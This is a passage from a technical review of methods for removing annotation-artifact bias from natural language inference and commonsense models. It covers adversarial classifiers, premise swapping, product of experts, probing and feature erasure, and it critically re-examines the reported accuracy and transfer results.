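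| Test data | Baseline | Adversarial classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, all | 84.5% | 81.6% |
| SNLI, easy | 97.2% | 92.5% |
| SNLI, hard | 58.9% | 59.9% |
| MultiNLI, all | 70.4% | 68.8% |
| MultiNLI, easy | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| MultiNLI, hard | 54.4% | 54.7% |

Here accuracy fell clearly on the easy examples and rose slightly on the hard ones, as one would expect if the model relied less on artifacts. But the hard SNLI subset has only 327 examples, so a one-point gain is about three more correct answers. The two subsets also cover only about a fifth of the test set. Judging from the overall scores, accuracy on the rest fell from about 83% to 80%. Those examples contain either no strong artifact or several that point to different labels. Some of the drop may come from the model relying less on weaker artifacts, but the model could also have lost useful information.

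Liu and colleagues suspect that the adversarial classifier disturbs the hypothesis encoder even on sentences without artifacts. To limit this, they gave examples with known artifacts more weight in the adversarial classifier's loss and examples without them more weight in the NLI classifier's loss. Adding these weights to the adversarial method raised accuracy on SNLI to 63.3% on the hard subset and 82.2% overall. Weighting without the adversarial classifier gave much of the same benefit, with 61.7% on the hard subset and 84.1% overall, both higher than with the adversarial classifier alone.

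### Training a model to predict the premise

Belinkov and colleagues used premise prediction only to motivate their loss. In *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021) implemented it by fine-tuning BART, a pretrained model that reads one text and generates another, to produce the premise from the hypothesis and the label. To classify a pair, they computed the probability of the actual premise given the hypothesis and each of the three labels, then chose the label that made it highest.

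This procedure treats all labels as equally likely before the premise comes in. Asael and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier gives no label an advantage on the basis of the hypothesis alone, if one averages its predictions over the premises that the model itself would generate. The results on SNLI were as follows:

| BART model | SNLI test set | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 90.78% | 81.04% |
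| Premise prediction | 70.80% | 73.16% |
| Premise prediction, then fine-tuned to classify | 86.30% | 82.20% |

The premise-predicting model no longer does better on the full test set than on the hard examples, and its predictions are essentially uncorrelated with those of a hypothesis-only model. Yet it gets fewer hard examples right than the ordinary classifier does. A small gap between the full-set and hard-example scores therefore does not show that a debiased model has become better at inference.

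Asael and colleagues attribute the loss to the difficulty of predicting the whole premise. Annotators who highlighted the words that explained each SNLI label marked fewer than 21% of the premise words on average. Much of the model's training therefore goes into predicting details, such as the colour of a shirt, that usually have no bearing on the label. Further training on the labels recovered most of the accuracy and put the model about one point ahead of the ordinary classifier on SNLI-hard, though a modest correlation with the hypothesis-only model returned. On MultiNLI the same procedure lowered accuracy by six points on the test set (85.67% to 79.66%) and by about two on the hard examples.

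### Transfer to other datasets

To measure transfer, Belinkov and colleagues tested their SNLI-trained models on SNLI-hard and eleven other test sets. These include SICK, both parts of MultiNLI, and several datasets built for narrower purposes:

- Add-One-RTE asks whether a sentence still follows after someone inserts or removes an adjective.
- FN+ replaces a word with a possible paraphrase.
- DPR replaces a pronoun with a noun it might refer to.
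- SPR asks whether a participant in an event had some property, such as being aware of it.
- SciTail pairs statements based on school science questions with sentences from other texts.
- MPE uses four captions of the same photo as its premise.
- JOCI rates how likely a statement is, given a context.
- The diagnostic set of GLUE, a collection of language tasks, contains hand-picked examples of particular linguistic phenomena.

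Several of these datasets have two labels, "entailed" and "not entailed". For them, Belinkov and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailed".

The adversarial classifier improved on the baseline on nine of the twelve test sets. Most gains were below two points, and the largest was 6.51 points on SPR. The models chosen for the other datasets lost an average of 1.11 points on SNLI. Swapping premises improved on the baseline on only five test sets, but the gains were much larger, including 31.11 points on SICK and 17.31 on Add-One-RTE. It lowered SNLI scores by an average of 11.19 points.

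Belinkov and colleagues then raised the strength settings of the adversarial classifier to between 1.5 and 5. The gain on SICK grew from 1.80 to 10.95 points, and a half-point loss on SciTail became a gain of 2.68. Accuracy fell by 1.82 points on SNLI and by 4.21 on SNLI-hard. They took this as evidence that debiasing helps most when the new dataset has no artifacts or has different ones from SNLI. The results on MultiNLI fit this account. The gains there were small, and a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI also works fairly well on MultiNLI, which suggests that the two datasets share artifacts.

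They also trained the debiased models further on a new dataset. With SICK, this usually gave better results than starting from the ordinary model, especially when there was little new training data. With MultiNLI, it made little or no difference.

### Checking the transfer gains

The nine improvements come from more than one model. For each dataset, Belinkov and colleagues chose the strength settings that did best on its development set, a labelled sample set aside for tuning, except for GLUE, where they tuned on MultiNLI. Someone who wants a model to cope with unfamiliar data usually won't have a labelled sample of that data to tune on.

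Choosing the settings this way also favours the debiasing methods. Six values for each of two settings give 36 possible models, which will differ somewhat in how well they transfer even if debiasing does nothing. Comparing the best of them with one baseline model could by itself produce gains of a point or so.

The large gains need a different check. Some of these datasets have very uneven labels, so a model can score well by giving nearly the same answer every time. Poliak and colleagues list the accuracy of always choosing the commonest label, and for the diagnostic set, *GLUE* (2018) gives the share of entailed pairs as 42%. The table compares these rates with the scores of Belinkov and colleagues' models:

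| Test set | Commonest label | Baseline | Adversarial classifier | Swapped premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-One-RTE | 85.27% | 66.15% | 66.15% | 83.46% |
| SPR | 65.44% | 52.48% | 58.99% | 65.42% |
| SciTail | 60.04% | 58.14% | 57.67% | 51.08% |
| FN+ | 57.48% | 50.87% | 52.48% | 57.03% |
| JOCI | 57.26% | 41.50% | 41.74% | 39.63% |
| SICK | 56.87% | 25.64% | 27.44% | 56.75% |
| DPR | 49.95% | 49.86% | 50.96% | 49.41% |
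| MPE | 42.40% | 57.65% | 58.10% | 52.35% |
| GLUE diagnostic | 42% | 38.50% | 40.49% | 43.21% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.45% | 45.86% | 47.24% | 43.76% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.22% | 47.57% | 49.24% | 43.66% |

On all five datasets where swapping improved accuracy, the model ends up close to the score it would get by always giving the most common label. It finishes just below that score on SICK, SPR, FN+ and Add-One-RTE, and about a point above it on GLUE. The most likely explanation is that the chosen models gave the same answer to most examples in these datasets. The model chosen for Add-One-RTE had also lost 49.63 points on SNLI, which left it at 34.59%, barely above the 34.28% that a constant answer would score. Its gain on Add-One-RTE therefore did not come from better inference. The scores alone cannot prove that the other models gave constant answers, but they provide no evidence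 of better inference either.

The adversarial classifier's results are less extreme, but five of its nine gains (SPR, FN+, JOCI, SICK and GLUE) also leave the model below the baseline of always choosing the most common label. A model below this baseline can improve simply by choosing that label more often. The gains on MPE, DPR and the two MultiNLI sets are better evidence because the debiased model beats the baseline there, but they are only 0.45 to 1.67 points, small enough for the choice of settings to matter. Stronger settings do not change these conclusions much. The large gain on SICK brings the model to 36.59%, still 20 points below the baseline.

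The SICK baseline of 25.64% is strangely low, below the one-third accuracy expected from random guessing among three labels. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained a similar model on SNLI without debiasing, and it scored 54.5% on SICK and 55.7% on MultiNLI. Compared with that model, swapping premises would have gained about two points on SICK instead of 31, and both methods would have scored lower on MultiNLI. Even BERT, trained on SNLI, reached only 56.9% on SICK, about the same as always predicting the most common label.

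### Training against twenty adversarial classifiers

Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, suspected that a single adversarial classifier was too weak, since a new classifier could still recover much of the label information from the hypothesis vector afterwards. They trained up to twenty at once, each with its own random starting weights. The encoder and the NLI classifier minimise

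(1 − λ) · L_NLI − (λ / n) · (L₁ + … + Lₙ),

where L₁ to Lₙ are the losses of the n adversarial classifiers. Each of those classifiers learns to lower its own loss, and gradient reversal again turns this into pressure on the encoder.

They compared the result with product of experts, the method of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. This method trains the NLI model jointly with a hypothesis-only model and multiplies their predicted probabilities. Examples that the hypothesis-only model already gets right then have less influence on training, and nothing directly forces information out of the hypothesis vector. The last two columns of the table show changes from Stacey and colleagues' own baseline, in percentage points:

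| Test set | Baseline, Belinkov and colleagues | Baseline, Stacey and colleagues | Product of experts | 20 adversarial classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 84.22% | 83.29% | −3.9 | +0.8 |
| SNLI-hard | 68.02% | 65.72% | +4.2 | +1.7 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 45.86% | 53.38% | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 47.57% | 52.91% | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| SICK | 25.64% | 50.61% | +1.7 | −0.4 |
| MPE | 57.65% | 57.30% | +1.2 | +0.5 |
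| JOCI | 41.50% | 40.77% | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| SciTail | 58.14% | 47.98% | −1.1 | +0.5 |
| Add-One-RTE | 66.15% | 61.24% | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| DPR | 49.86% | 46.30% | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| GLUE diagnostic | 38.50% | 43.12% | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| FN+ | 50.87% | 38.43% | +0.7 | +12.2 |
| SPR | 52.48% | 30.35% | +9.2 | +13.5 |
| Average change | | | +1.2 | +2.5 |

With twenty adversarial classifiers, accuracy rose on both SNLI and SNLI-hard, so adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy on the original test data. The evidence is stronger for SNLI-hard. Stacey and colleagues trained ten baseline and ten debiased models from different random starting points, and the debiased models scored 1.6 points higher on SNLI-hard on average (p = 0.015). With a single adversarial classifier, the gain was 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). They report no significance test for the 0.8-point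 gain on SNLI.

However, their baseline is weaker than the earlier one. After debiasing, their model scores about 84.1% on SNLI and 67.4% on SNLI-hard, both slightly below the scores of Belinkov and colleagues' InferSent without debiasing.

The average gain of 2.5 points depends heavily on FN+ and SPR. These datasets have two labels, and the baseline scored 38.43% and 30.35% on them, which is worse than random guessing. Debiasing raised the scores to about 50.6% and 43.9%, still below the accuracy from always predicting the most common label and no better than Belinkov and colleagues' undebiased baseline. Without these two datasets and SNLI itself, the average gain over the remaining ten is about 0.6 points for twenty adversarial classifiers and 1.0 for product of experts, which reverses their ranking.

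The two baselines also differ by 25 points on SICK, 22 on SPR, 12 on FN+ and 10 on SciTail, although both are versions of InferSent trained on SNLI. These differences are larger than most of the effects attributed to debiasing. A gain on one of these datasets is therefore weak evidence for debiasing unless it appears across repeated runs and against a baseline that performs normally.

The SNLI results also raise doubts about why the method helps. Taking SNLI-hard as a third of the test set again, one can estimate accuracy on the easy examples:

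| Model | Easy (estimated) | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 92% | 65.7% |
| Product of experts | 84% | 69.9% |
| 20 adversarial classifiers | 92% | 67.4% |

Product of experts gains accuracy on hard examples and loses it on easy ones, as expected of a model that relies less on artifacts. The model trained against twenty adversarial classifiers also improves on hard examples, but loses no accuracy on easy ones. It may have become slightly better at the task in general, perhaps because the extra loss terms act as regularisation, a constraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

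Asael and colleagues list 79.39% on SNLI and 69.92% on SNLI-hard as the scores of Stacey and colleagues. Those numbers match the product-of-experts column, so they make training against several adversarial classifiers appear to reduce SNLI accuracy more than it did.

Stacey and colleagues also varied λ, the weight on the adversarial losses. With one adversarial classifier, values of 0.9 and above removed more of the label information from the hypothesis vector, but NLI accuracy dropped sharply. They concluded that training was removing valuable information about the hypothesis along with the artifacts, much as the reviewer of the earlier paper had suggested. With twenty adversarial classifiers, there was no such drop in NLI accuracy, even at 0.999, the highest value they tried.

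## What remains in the model after adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to remove any information in the hypothesis vector that reveals the label. Accuracy scores cannot show whether it has, so researchers also examine the trained encoder. They freeze its weights, run the hypotheses through it, and train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the resulting vectors alone. They then test the probe on held-out hypotheses. On SNLI, the probe should score about 34% if the vectors contain no information about the label. A hypothesis-only model trained from scratch scores 67% to 69%, which roughly indicates how much information about the label the hypotheses contain.

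### Why defeating the adversarial classifier is not enough

By the end of training, the adversarial classifier usually predicts the label poorly. This may only mean that the encoder changes faster than the classifier can adapt. Suppose one number in the hypothesis vector is positive for contradictions and negative for everything else. Once the adversarial classifier has learned this rule, the encoder can make its predictions wrong by swapping the signs. The number is as informative as before, and a new classifier trained on the frozen vectors would soon learn the reversed rule.

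In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a model to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversarial classifier was trained to predict the race of each tweet's author, using dialect as a proxy. After 50 passes through the data, the adversarial classifier scored 49.0%, against 50% for guessing. A probe with the same architecture scored 56.0% when trained and tested on the same data, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without adversarial training, the probe scored 64.5%. Using five adversarial classifiers lowered the probe's score to 54.8%, but with ten the model could no longer learn the sentiment task.

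Probes can also find patterns that don't hold beyond one dataset. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiments on age and gender, but not race. The gender probe scored 53.7% on held-out tweets from the original collection, but between 48.3% and 52.6% on five other collections. A probe of the model without adversarial training did no better on those five. The probes had apparently learned correlations specific to one sample. This objection matters less for annotation artifacts, which are by definition patterns in a particular dataset. A probe that predicts the labels of held-out SNLI hypotheses has found what adversarial training was meant to remove.

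### How much label information remains

Belinkov and colleagues ran this test on the InferSent models they had trained against one adversarial classifier. The adversarial classifier did badly, as intended, but a new classifier trained on the frozen hypothesis vectors performed nearly as well as a full hypothesis-only model.

Belinkov and colleagues also probed an encoder with random weights, which had learned nothing from SNLI, and the probe scored 63.26%. They suspect the probe relies on the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the encoder's input. These were trained earlier on other text, and adversarial training never changed them. "Nobody" therefore always enters the encoder as the same numbers, and even a random mixture of word embeddings preserves much of that information. A probe score near 63% means that adversarial training has removed little more information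 than random mixing would. Belinkov and colleagues suggest applying adversarial training to the embeddings too.

Swapping in random premises removed more. At stronger settings, recovery fell below that of the random encoder, but NLI accuracy fell as well.

Stacey and colleagues tested whether more adversarial classifiers would help. After each training run they froze the encoder, trained twenty probes and reported the best score:

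| Size of hypothesis vector | No adversarial classifier | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 numbers | 65% | 44% | 42% | 43% | 44% |
| 512 numbers | 65% | 52% | 45% | 44% | 44% |
| 1,024 numbers | 66% | 58% | 53% | 52% | 52% |
| 2,048 numbers | 66% | 62% | 58% | 57% | 53% |

With vectors of 2,048 numbers, the size InferSent normally uses, one adversarial classifier barely reduced recovery of the label, while twenty reduced it substantially. Label information was much easier to remove from smaller vectors, perhaps because they have less room to store it in several places. When Stacey and colleagues repeated the comparison between one and five adversarial classifiers with ten random starting points, five removed significantly more at every size except 256. The lowest score in the table, 42%, is still above the 34% expected if no label information remained.

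### What linear probes miss

The probes in the table are linear, meaning that they score each label with a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. Stacey and colleagues also tried non-linear probes, which can detect combinations of those numbers:

| Adversarial classifiers in training | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 linear, 2,048 numbers | 56% | 66% |
| 10 non-linear, 2,048 numbers | 61% | 62% |
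| 5 linear, 512 numbers | 44% | 66% |
| 5 non-linear, 512 numbers | 55% | 60% |

After an encoder was trained against linear classifiers, a non-linear probe could still reach 66%, the same score that a linear probe gets without adversarial training. A non-linear probe might have scored somewhat higher on the original vectors, so the training may have removed some information. But much of the apparent removal was a change in how the encoder stored the information. In medical imaging, *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) similarly reports that non-linear probes of a chest X-ray model reveal demographic information that linear probes miss.

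Stacey and colleagues argue that this need not matter, because a model cannot be influenced by the artifact if the type of classifier it uses cannot relearn the artifact from the vectors. At best, this guarantee applies when the probe falls to chance, but theirs fell only to 53% at the usual vector size.

Even when a linear probe cannot detect a feature, a linear classifier with more than two labels may still reveal it, as *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows. For example, vectors of two numbers can be plotted as points on a plane, and a feature might be present in the top-right and bottom-left quarters and absent in the other two. No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe can fail completely. But a linear classifier with four labels can assign one to each quarter, and its output then reveals the feature exactly. The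 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a classifier with two labels cannot reveal a binary feature in this way, but the proof does not cover NLI, which has three labels.

### Debiasing that makes artifacts easier to detect

Reweighting and ensemble methods change how much the model learns from examples that a shortcut already solves. They are not designed to remove anything from the representation. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), Mendelson and Belinkov found that a model that relies less on a shortcut usually keeps more information about it.

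They trained BERT models with and without these methods, then used linear probes to detect the shortcut features. One probe predicted whether the hypothesis contained any of 27 negation words, and another whether all its words also occurred in the premise.

Many of these probes were right about 90% of the time, which makes their accuracies hard to compare. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured how easily a probe learns, using a method called online coding. Imagine two people who both have the representations, but only one of whom knows the correct answers for the probe and has to send them to the other in as few bits as possible:

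1. The sender transmits the first 2% of the answers without compression, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible answers.
2. Both people train the same probe on the answers sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next batch. An answer to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has all n answers.

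If L_online is the total number of bits, the compression is

C = (n · log₂ K) / L_online.

A compression of 1 means that the probe saved no bits, while a high value means that it became accurate after seeing few examples. With two possible answers, each answer takes one bit uncompressed, so a compression of 3.2 corresponds to about 0.31 bits per answer and 4.9 to about 0.20.

The table shows some of the results for word overlap in models trained on MultiNLI. The last column gives accuracy on the HANS examples where all the hypothesis words occur in the premise but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Confidence regularisation and debiased focal loss are reweighting methods.

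| BERT model | Compression | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary NLI training | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts | 3.6 | 63.5% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 74.0% |

All eight debiased models tested in this setting had higher compression than the ordinary one. The same happened with negation words on SNLI, where compression rose from 3.48 to as much as 5.24. Increasing the strength of debiased focal loss also made word overlap steadily easier to detect, which is good evidence that debiasing itself caused this.

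The relationship does not always hold. On SNLI, two of the methods improved HANS accuracy while making word overlap slightly harder to detect. Mendelson and Belinkov calculated the correlation between robustness and compression for seven combinations of dataset and shortcut. Six were positive, between 0.29 and 0.76, and one was −0.26. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and none would be significant at the 5% level on its own. The evidence that debiasing makes these features easier to detect is therefore stronger than the evidence that the most robust models show the largest increase.

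Mendelson and Belinkov point out that the increase is not necessarily bad. A model may need the feature to avoid the shortcut. For example, to determine that "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", it has to use grammar when the words match, and information about word overlap could help it do so.

### What a model stores and what it uses

One objection to all these results is that a probe shows what information a representation contains, but not whether the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training models on MultiNLI pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so that tense could not help predict the label. Probes of these models still detected tense with 78% to 83% accuracy on sentences with varied tenses, where guessing would give 50%. Probes of models trained on the same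 number of ordinary MultiNLI pairs were about as accurate.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced the pretrained embeddings with random ones before NLI training, probing accuracy on tense dropped to between 60% and 63%. But the embeddings did not explain all of it. In an artificial task where only the first letter of each string mattered, they inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes still detected the "c" well above chance, though less well when the encoder was smaller.

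A high probe score therefore does not show that a debiased model still relies on artifacts. The hypothesis vector may encode the word "nobody" even if the NLI classifier does not predict contradiction from that word alone.

Ravichander and colleagues consider a low score more informative, but intermediate scores can be ambiguous. When Kumar and colleagues trained MultiNLI models against a classifier for negation words, a probe's accuracy fell only to the level set by the correlation between negation and contradiction. If the two go together in 80% of examples, a probe can detect negation 80% of the time just from whether the model predicts contradiction. The probe could therefore get the same score whether or not the model still uses negation words. This problem does not affect the label probes of InferSent, whose hypothesis encoder does not receive the premise. It could affect probes of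 BERT, which processes both sentences together, although Mendelson and Belinkov found the same trends when they examined each label separately.

Testing the model's predictions avoids the problem. Belinkov and colleagues took ten words that usually signal contradiction in SNLI and measured how often each model predicted contradiction when a hypothesis contained one of them. With one version of the adversarial classifier, the rate fell for four words, rose for three and stayed the same for three. One version of premise swapping lowered the rate for all ten, by 43% to 88%, but a stronger version raised it for most of them.

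The baseline figures in that test are puzzling, however, because they imply that ordinary InferSent predicted contradiction for only 42% of hypotheses containing "Nobody", all of which were contradictions. A model that gets about 92% of the easy examples right should do much better, so the published figures may not measure quite what the paper describes.

### Erasing a chosen feature

Later methods try to erase a specific feature from a trained model's representations. *LEACE* (2023) does this with a formula instead of training an encoder against an adversarial classifier. The formula provably prevents every linear classifier from detecting the feature, while changing the representation as little as possible. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that non-linear classifiers may still recover the feature, and that the guarantee does not automatically extend to data not used to fit the formula.

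In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) compared several such methods on MultiNLI. They added two exclamation marks to some hypotheses, so that the marks predicted contradiction in the training data but not in the test data. Performance suffered with a single linear adversarial classifier because the model still used the marks. LEACE and INLP removed information needed for the task as well as information about the marks.

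Holstege and colleagues designed a method to avoid this. It estimates the directions for the marks and the task together, and removes a direction only if it predicts the marks better than it predicts the task. On a BERT model that had never seen the marks in training, it was the only method they tested that did not lower accuracy, but it did about as well as LEACE on a model that had learned to use the marks. The researchers suspect training had mixed the two kinds of information in BERT's representation. Real artifacts such as "nobody" may be even harder to separate from the task, because they are part of the sentence's meaning.

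### Whether removal explains the transfer gains

Stacey and colleagues argue that better transfer is evidence for debiasing only if the artifact also becomes harder to recover. Their results seem at first to meet this standard. Twenty adversarial classifiers made the artifact harder to recover than a single classifier did, and they raised average accuracy across the thirteen test sets by 2.5 points, compared with 1.6 for the single classifier.

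However, the gains shrink to about 0.6 and 0.3 points when SNLI and the two datasets with the lowest baseline scores, FN+ and SPR, are excluded. The probing and transfer results also come from different models. The main probing experiments used an encoder that reads each sentence in one direction, while the transfer tests used one that reads it in both. For the transfer tests, Stacey and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best validation accuracy, not those that removed the most information. The models that transferred better may therefore have retained more of that information than the 53% recovery figure suggests.

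Transfer can also improve without removing bias information from the model. Belinkov and colleagues' adversarially trained models made small gains on several datasets, although a probe could still recover most of the label information. Product of experts, which does not try to remove this information, produced slightly larger gains than training with twenty adversarial classifiers on the ten datasets other than SNLI, FN+ and SPR. In Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments, accuracy on HANS rose by as much as 36 points while word overlap became easier to detect in the model.

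Transfer can thus improve even when the artifact remains in the representation, and there is little evidence that removing it caused the gains from adversarial training. Those gains could also come from regularisation, or from a classifier that gives the artifact less weight. Probing and transfer-testing the same models would help distinguish these explanations, especially with 256-dimensional vectors, where adversarial training can reduce recovery to 42%.

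## Adversarial training on commonsense tasks

Training against an adversarial classifier changed accuracy on SNLI by at most about three points at the settings researchers chose, but accuracy fell by much more in the one available experiment on commonsense questions. In *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*, Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues (2021) applied the method to RoBERTa on two multiple-choice benchmarks, COPA and Commonsense Explanation. RoBERTa-large dropped from 86.4% to 61.6% on COPA, where guessing would score 50%. They described the drop as expected, but the model's no longer using dataset artifacts can explain only a small part of it.

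### Artifacts in the answer choices

A COPA question gives a premise and two possible causes or effects. Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)* describes 500 development and 500 test questions, with the correct answer in a random position. Because there is no separate training set, researchers train on the development questions.

*When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, an earlier paper by Kavumba's group, traces RoBERTa's answer-only score of 59.6% on COPA to words that are unevenly spread between right and wrong answers. It uses three measures for a word k in a dataset of n questions:

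- The applicability of k is the number of questions in which k appears in one answer but not the other.
- The productivity of k is the share of those questions in which the answer containing k is correct.
- The coverage of k is its applicability divided by n.

In 106 of the 500 training questions, "a" appears in only one of the answers, so its coverage is 21.2%. That answer is correct in 57.5% of the 106 questions, which is the productivity of "a". A model that always chose the answer with "a", and guessed on the other questions, would score (0.212 × 57.5) + (0.788 × 50) = 51.6%. A word with a productivity below 50% can also help a model. The productivity of "the" is 38.8%, so the answer without "the" is usually right.

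These clues are weak. If a coin toss decided each of the 106 questions, the split would be at least as uneven as that of "a" about one time in seven. To reach 59.6%, a model has to combine many such clues or use patterns that don't show up in single-word counts.

The artifacts in Commonsense Explanation are much stronger. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2019) introduced the benchmark in *Does It Make Sense?* with 2,021 items. Each has a nonsensical statement, such as "He put an elephant into the fridge", and three possible reasons why it makes no sense. Only one is right ("An elephant is much bigger than a fridge"); a wrong one is "An elephant cannot eat a fridge". The researchers asked annotators to write wrong reasons that were true in themselves, similar in length to the right one, and about the same things as the statement, partly to stop models from succeeding without reading the statement.

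Despite the precautions, Kavumba and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large scored 85.4% from the answers alone and RoBERTa-base scored 82.1%, while guessing would score 33.3%. One clue to the correct answer is negation, since people often explain why something is absurd by saying what cannot happen. In *SemEval-2020 Task 4*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020) released a larger version with 10,000 training items, in which negative words are about three times as common in correct reasons as in wrong ones. Kavumba and colleagues found that "not" had a productivity of 72% and a coverage of 47% in the training data.

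A model that chose the answer with "not" where possible and guessed elsewhere would score only about 52%, so the answer-only models must also use other information. Some of it may be legitimate, because the three reasons reveal a good deal about the missing statement. For example, a reader who sees that all three concern elephants and fridges can probably guess it.

### How much accuracy RoBERTa lost

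Kavumba and colleagues used the training objective of Belinkov and colleagues, with an adversarial classifier that predicts the correct choice from a representation of the answers. They called a test item easy if an answer-only model got it right in all three of its training runs, and hard otherwise. COPA has 190 easy and 310 hard test items, and Commonsense Explanation has 1,572 and 449. The table shows accuracy with ordinary training and then with adversarial training:

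| Benchmark and model | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA, RoBERTa-large | 90.5% → 70.0% | 83.9% → 56.5% | 86.4% → 61.6% |
| COPA, RoBERTa-base | 80.0% → 76.3% | 71.3% → 57.0% | 74.6% → 64.4% |
| Commonsense Explanation, RoBERTa-large | 98.0% → 94.0% | 79.1% → 59.0% | 93.8% → 86.2% |
| Commonsense Explanation, RoBERTa-base | 95.0% → 93.8% | 62.1% → 54.8% | 87.7% → 85.2% |

After adversarial training, RoBERTa-large did only two points better on COPA than a model that isn't given the premise. It also did worse than RoBERTa-base, which it had led by 12 points before the adversarial training. A 2011 method that needs no training on COPA scores 65.4% by measuring how strongly the words of the premise and the answer are associated in a large collection of text.

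### Whether lost artifacts can explain the drop

Kavumba and colleagues write that the result is similar to what Belinkov and colleagues found in NLI. The direction is the same, but the adversarial classifier in the NLI experiment lowered SNLI accuracy by 0.7 points.

The answer-only scores allow a rough estimate of how much the artifacts add to accuracy. Suppose RoBERTa-large solves some COPA questions and relies on answer clues for the rest, and these clues are right 59.6% of the time. To score 86.4%, it must solve about 66% of the questions. If it had to guess on the others, it would score about 83%. On these assumptions, losing the artifacts would lower accuracy by about 3 points, but the actual drop was 25 points.

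For Commonsense Explanation, the same calculation gives a possible loss of about 22 points, because the answers reveal much more. The actual loss of 7.6 points is well below that, so the overall score alone would give no reason to suspect damage.

Most of RoBERTa-large's additional errors are on the hard items. These items account for about 85 of the 124 additional errors on COPA and about 90 of the 153 on Commonsense Explanation, where they make up less than a quarter of the test set. Losing the answer clues should not have this effect, because those clues often point to the wrong answer on the hard items. Judging from its average score, the answer-only model got only about 35% of the hard COPA items right.

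The gap between easy and hard items, which successful debiasing should narrow, also grew in all four comparisons. For RoBERTa-large, it went from 6.6 to 13.5 points on COPA and from 18.9 to 35.0 on Commonsense Explanation. We would expect the gap to widen if a model had lost some of its ability to relate the answers to the premise but could still use clues in the answers. It could also widen if the hard items are more difficult for other reasons and general damage to the model affects them most.

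### Possible causes of the damage

One possible cause is that RoBERTa, like BERT but unlike InferSent, normally encodes both texts together. Kavumba and colleagues do not explain how they obtained a representation of the answers alone. If the premise influenced that representation, the adversarial classifier could have learned the real task, and gradient reversal would have trained RoBERTa to fail at it. If they ran the answers through RoBERTa separately, the reversed gradient would still have changed weights that the model uses to encode the premise.

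Kavumba and colleagues tried ten values between 0.1 and 1 for each of the two strengths, λ_Loss and λ_Enc, and reported the combination that did best on the development set. At the weakest combination, training multiplies the reversed gradient by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 before it reaches the encoder. Training with so small a gradient should usually be close to ordinary training, so it is odd that the best of the 100 combinations lost 25 points. Unstable training or an implementation error seems at least as plausible an explanation as too much adversarial pressure.

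Large models' accuracy can vary widely between runs when they have only 500 training questions. In *Improving Commonsense Causal Reasoning by Adversarial Training and Data Augmentation*, Staliūnaitė, Gorinski and Iacobacci (2021) trained RoBERTa-large on 400 COPA questions from 20 random starting points per learning rate. Even after they dropped the two best and two worst runs, test accuracy ranged from 79% to 91%. Kavumba and colleagues do not state how many runs their scores are based on. Their development set was also small, with 50 questions for choosing among 100 combinations of settings if they kept to their usual 9:1 split.

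But a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation. Commonsense Explanation appears to have had 10,000 training items, and RoBERTa-large still lost 20 points on its hard subset. RoBERTa-large can also do well on COPA with very little training. It scored 78.1% after Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (*Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, 2022) trained it on eight questions worded to resemble its pretraining task. It did about equally well on the easy and hard items (79.1% and 77.4%), which suggests that eight examples were too few for it to learn the answer clues.

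Kavumba and colleagues did not probe the adversarially trained models for remaining clues or test the models on new data. Their study appears to be the only published test of an adversarial classifier on a text-based commonsense benchmark. It is good evidence that one implementation damaged RoBERTa, but weak evidence about how adversarial training affects commonsense models in general.

The closest parallel comes from models that answer questions about images. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018) describes training such a model against a classifier that receives only the question. If the adversarial pressure is too strong, the question encoding loses even basic information, such as the question type, and the main model also performs badly.

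### Adding mirrored questions

Kavumba's group had already tried changing the training data instead. For each of the 500 COPA training questions, they had a fluent English speaker write a new premise that made the wrong answer right:

| Premise | "I bleached the shirt" | "I patched the shirt" |
|---|---|---|
| The stain came out of the shirt. | Correct | Wrong |
| The shirt did not have a hole anymore. | Wrong | Correct |

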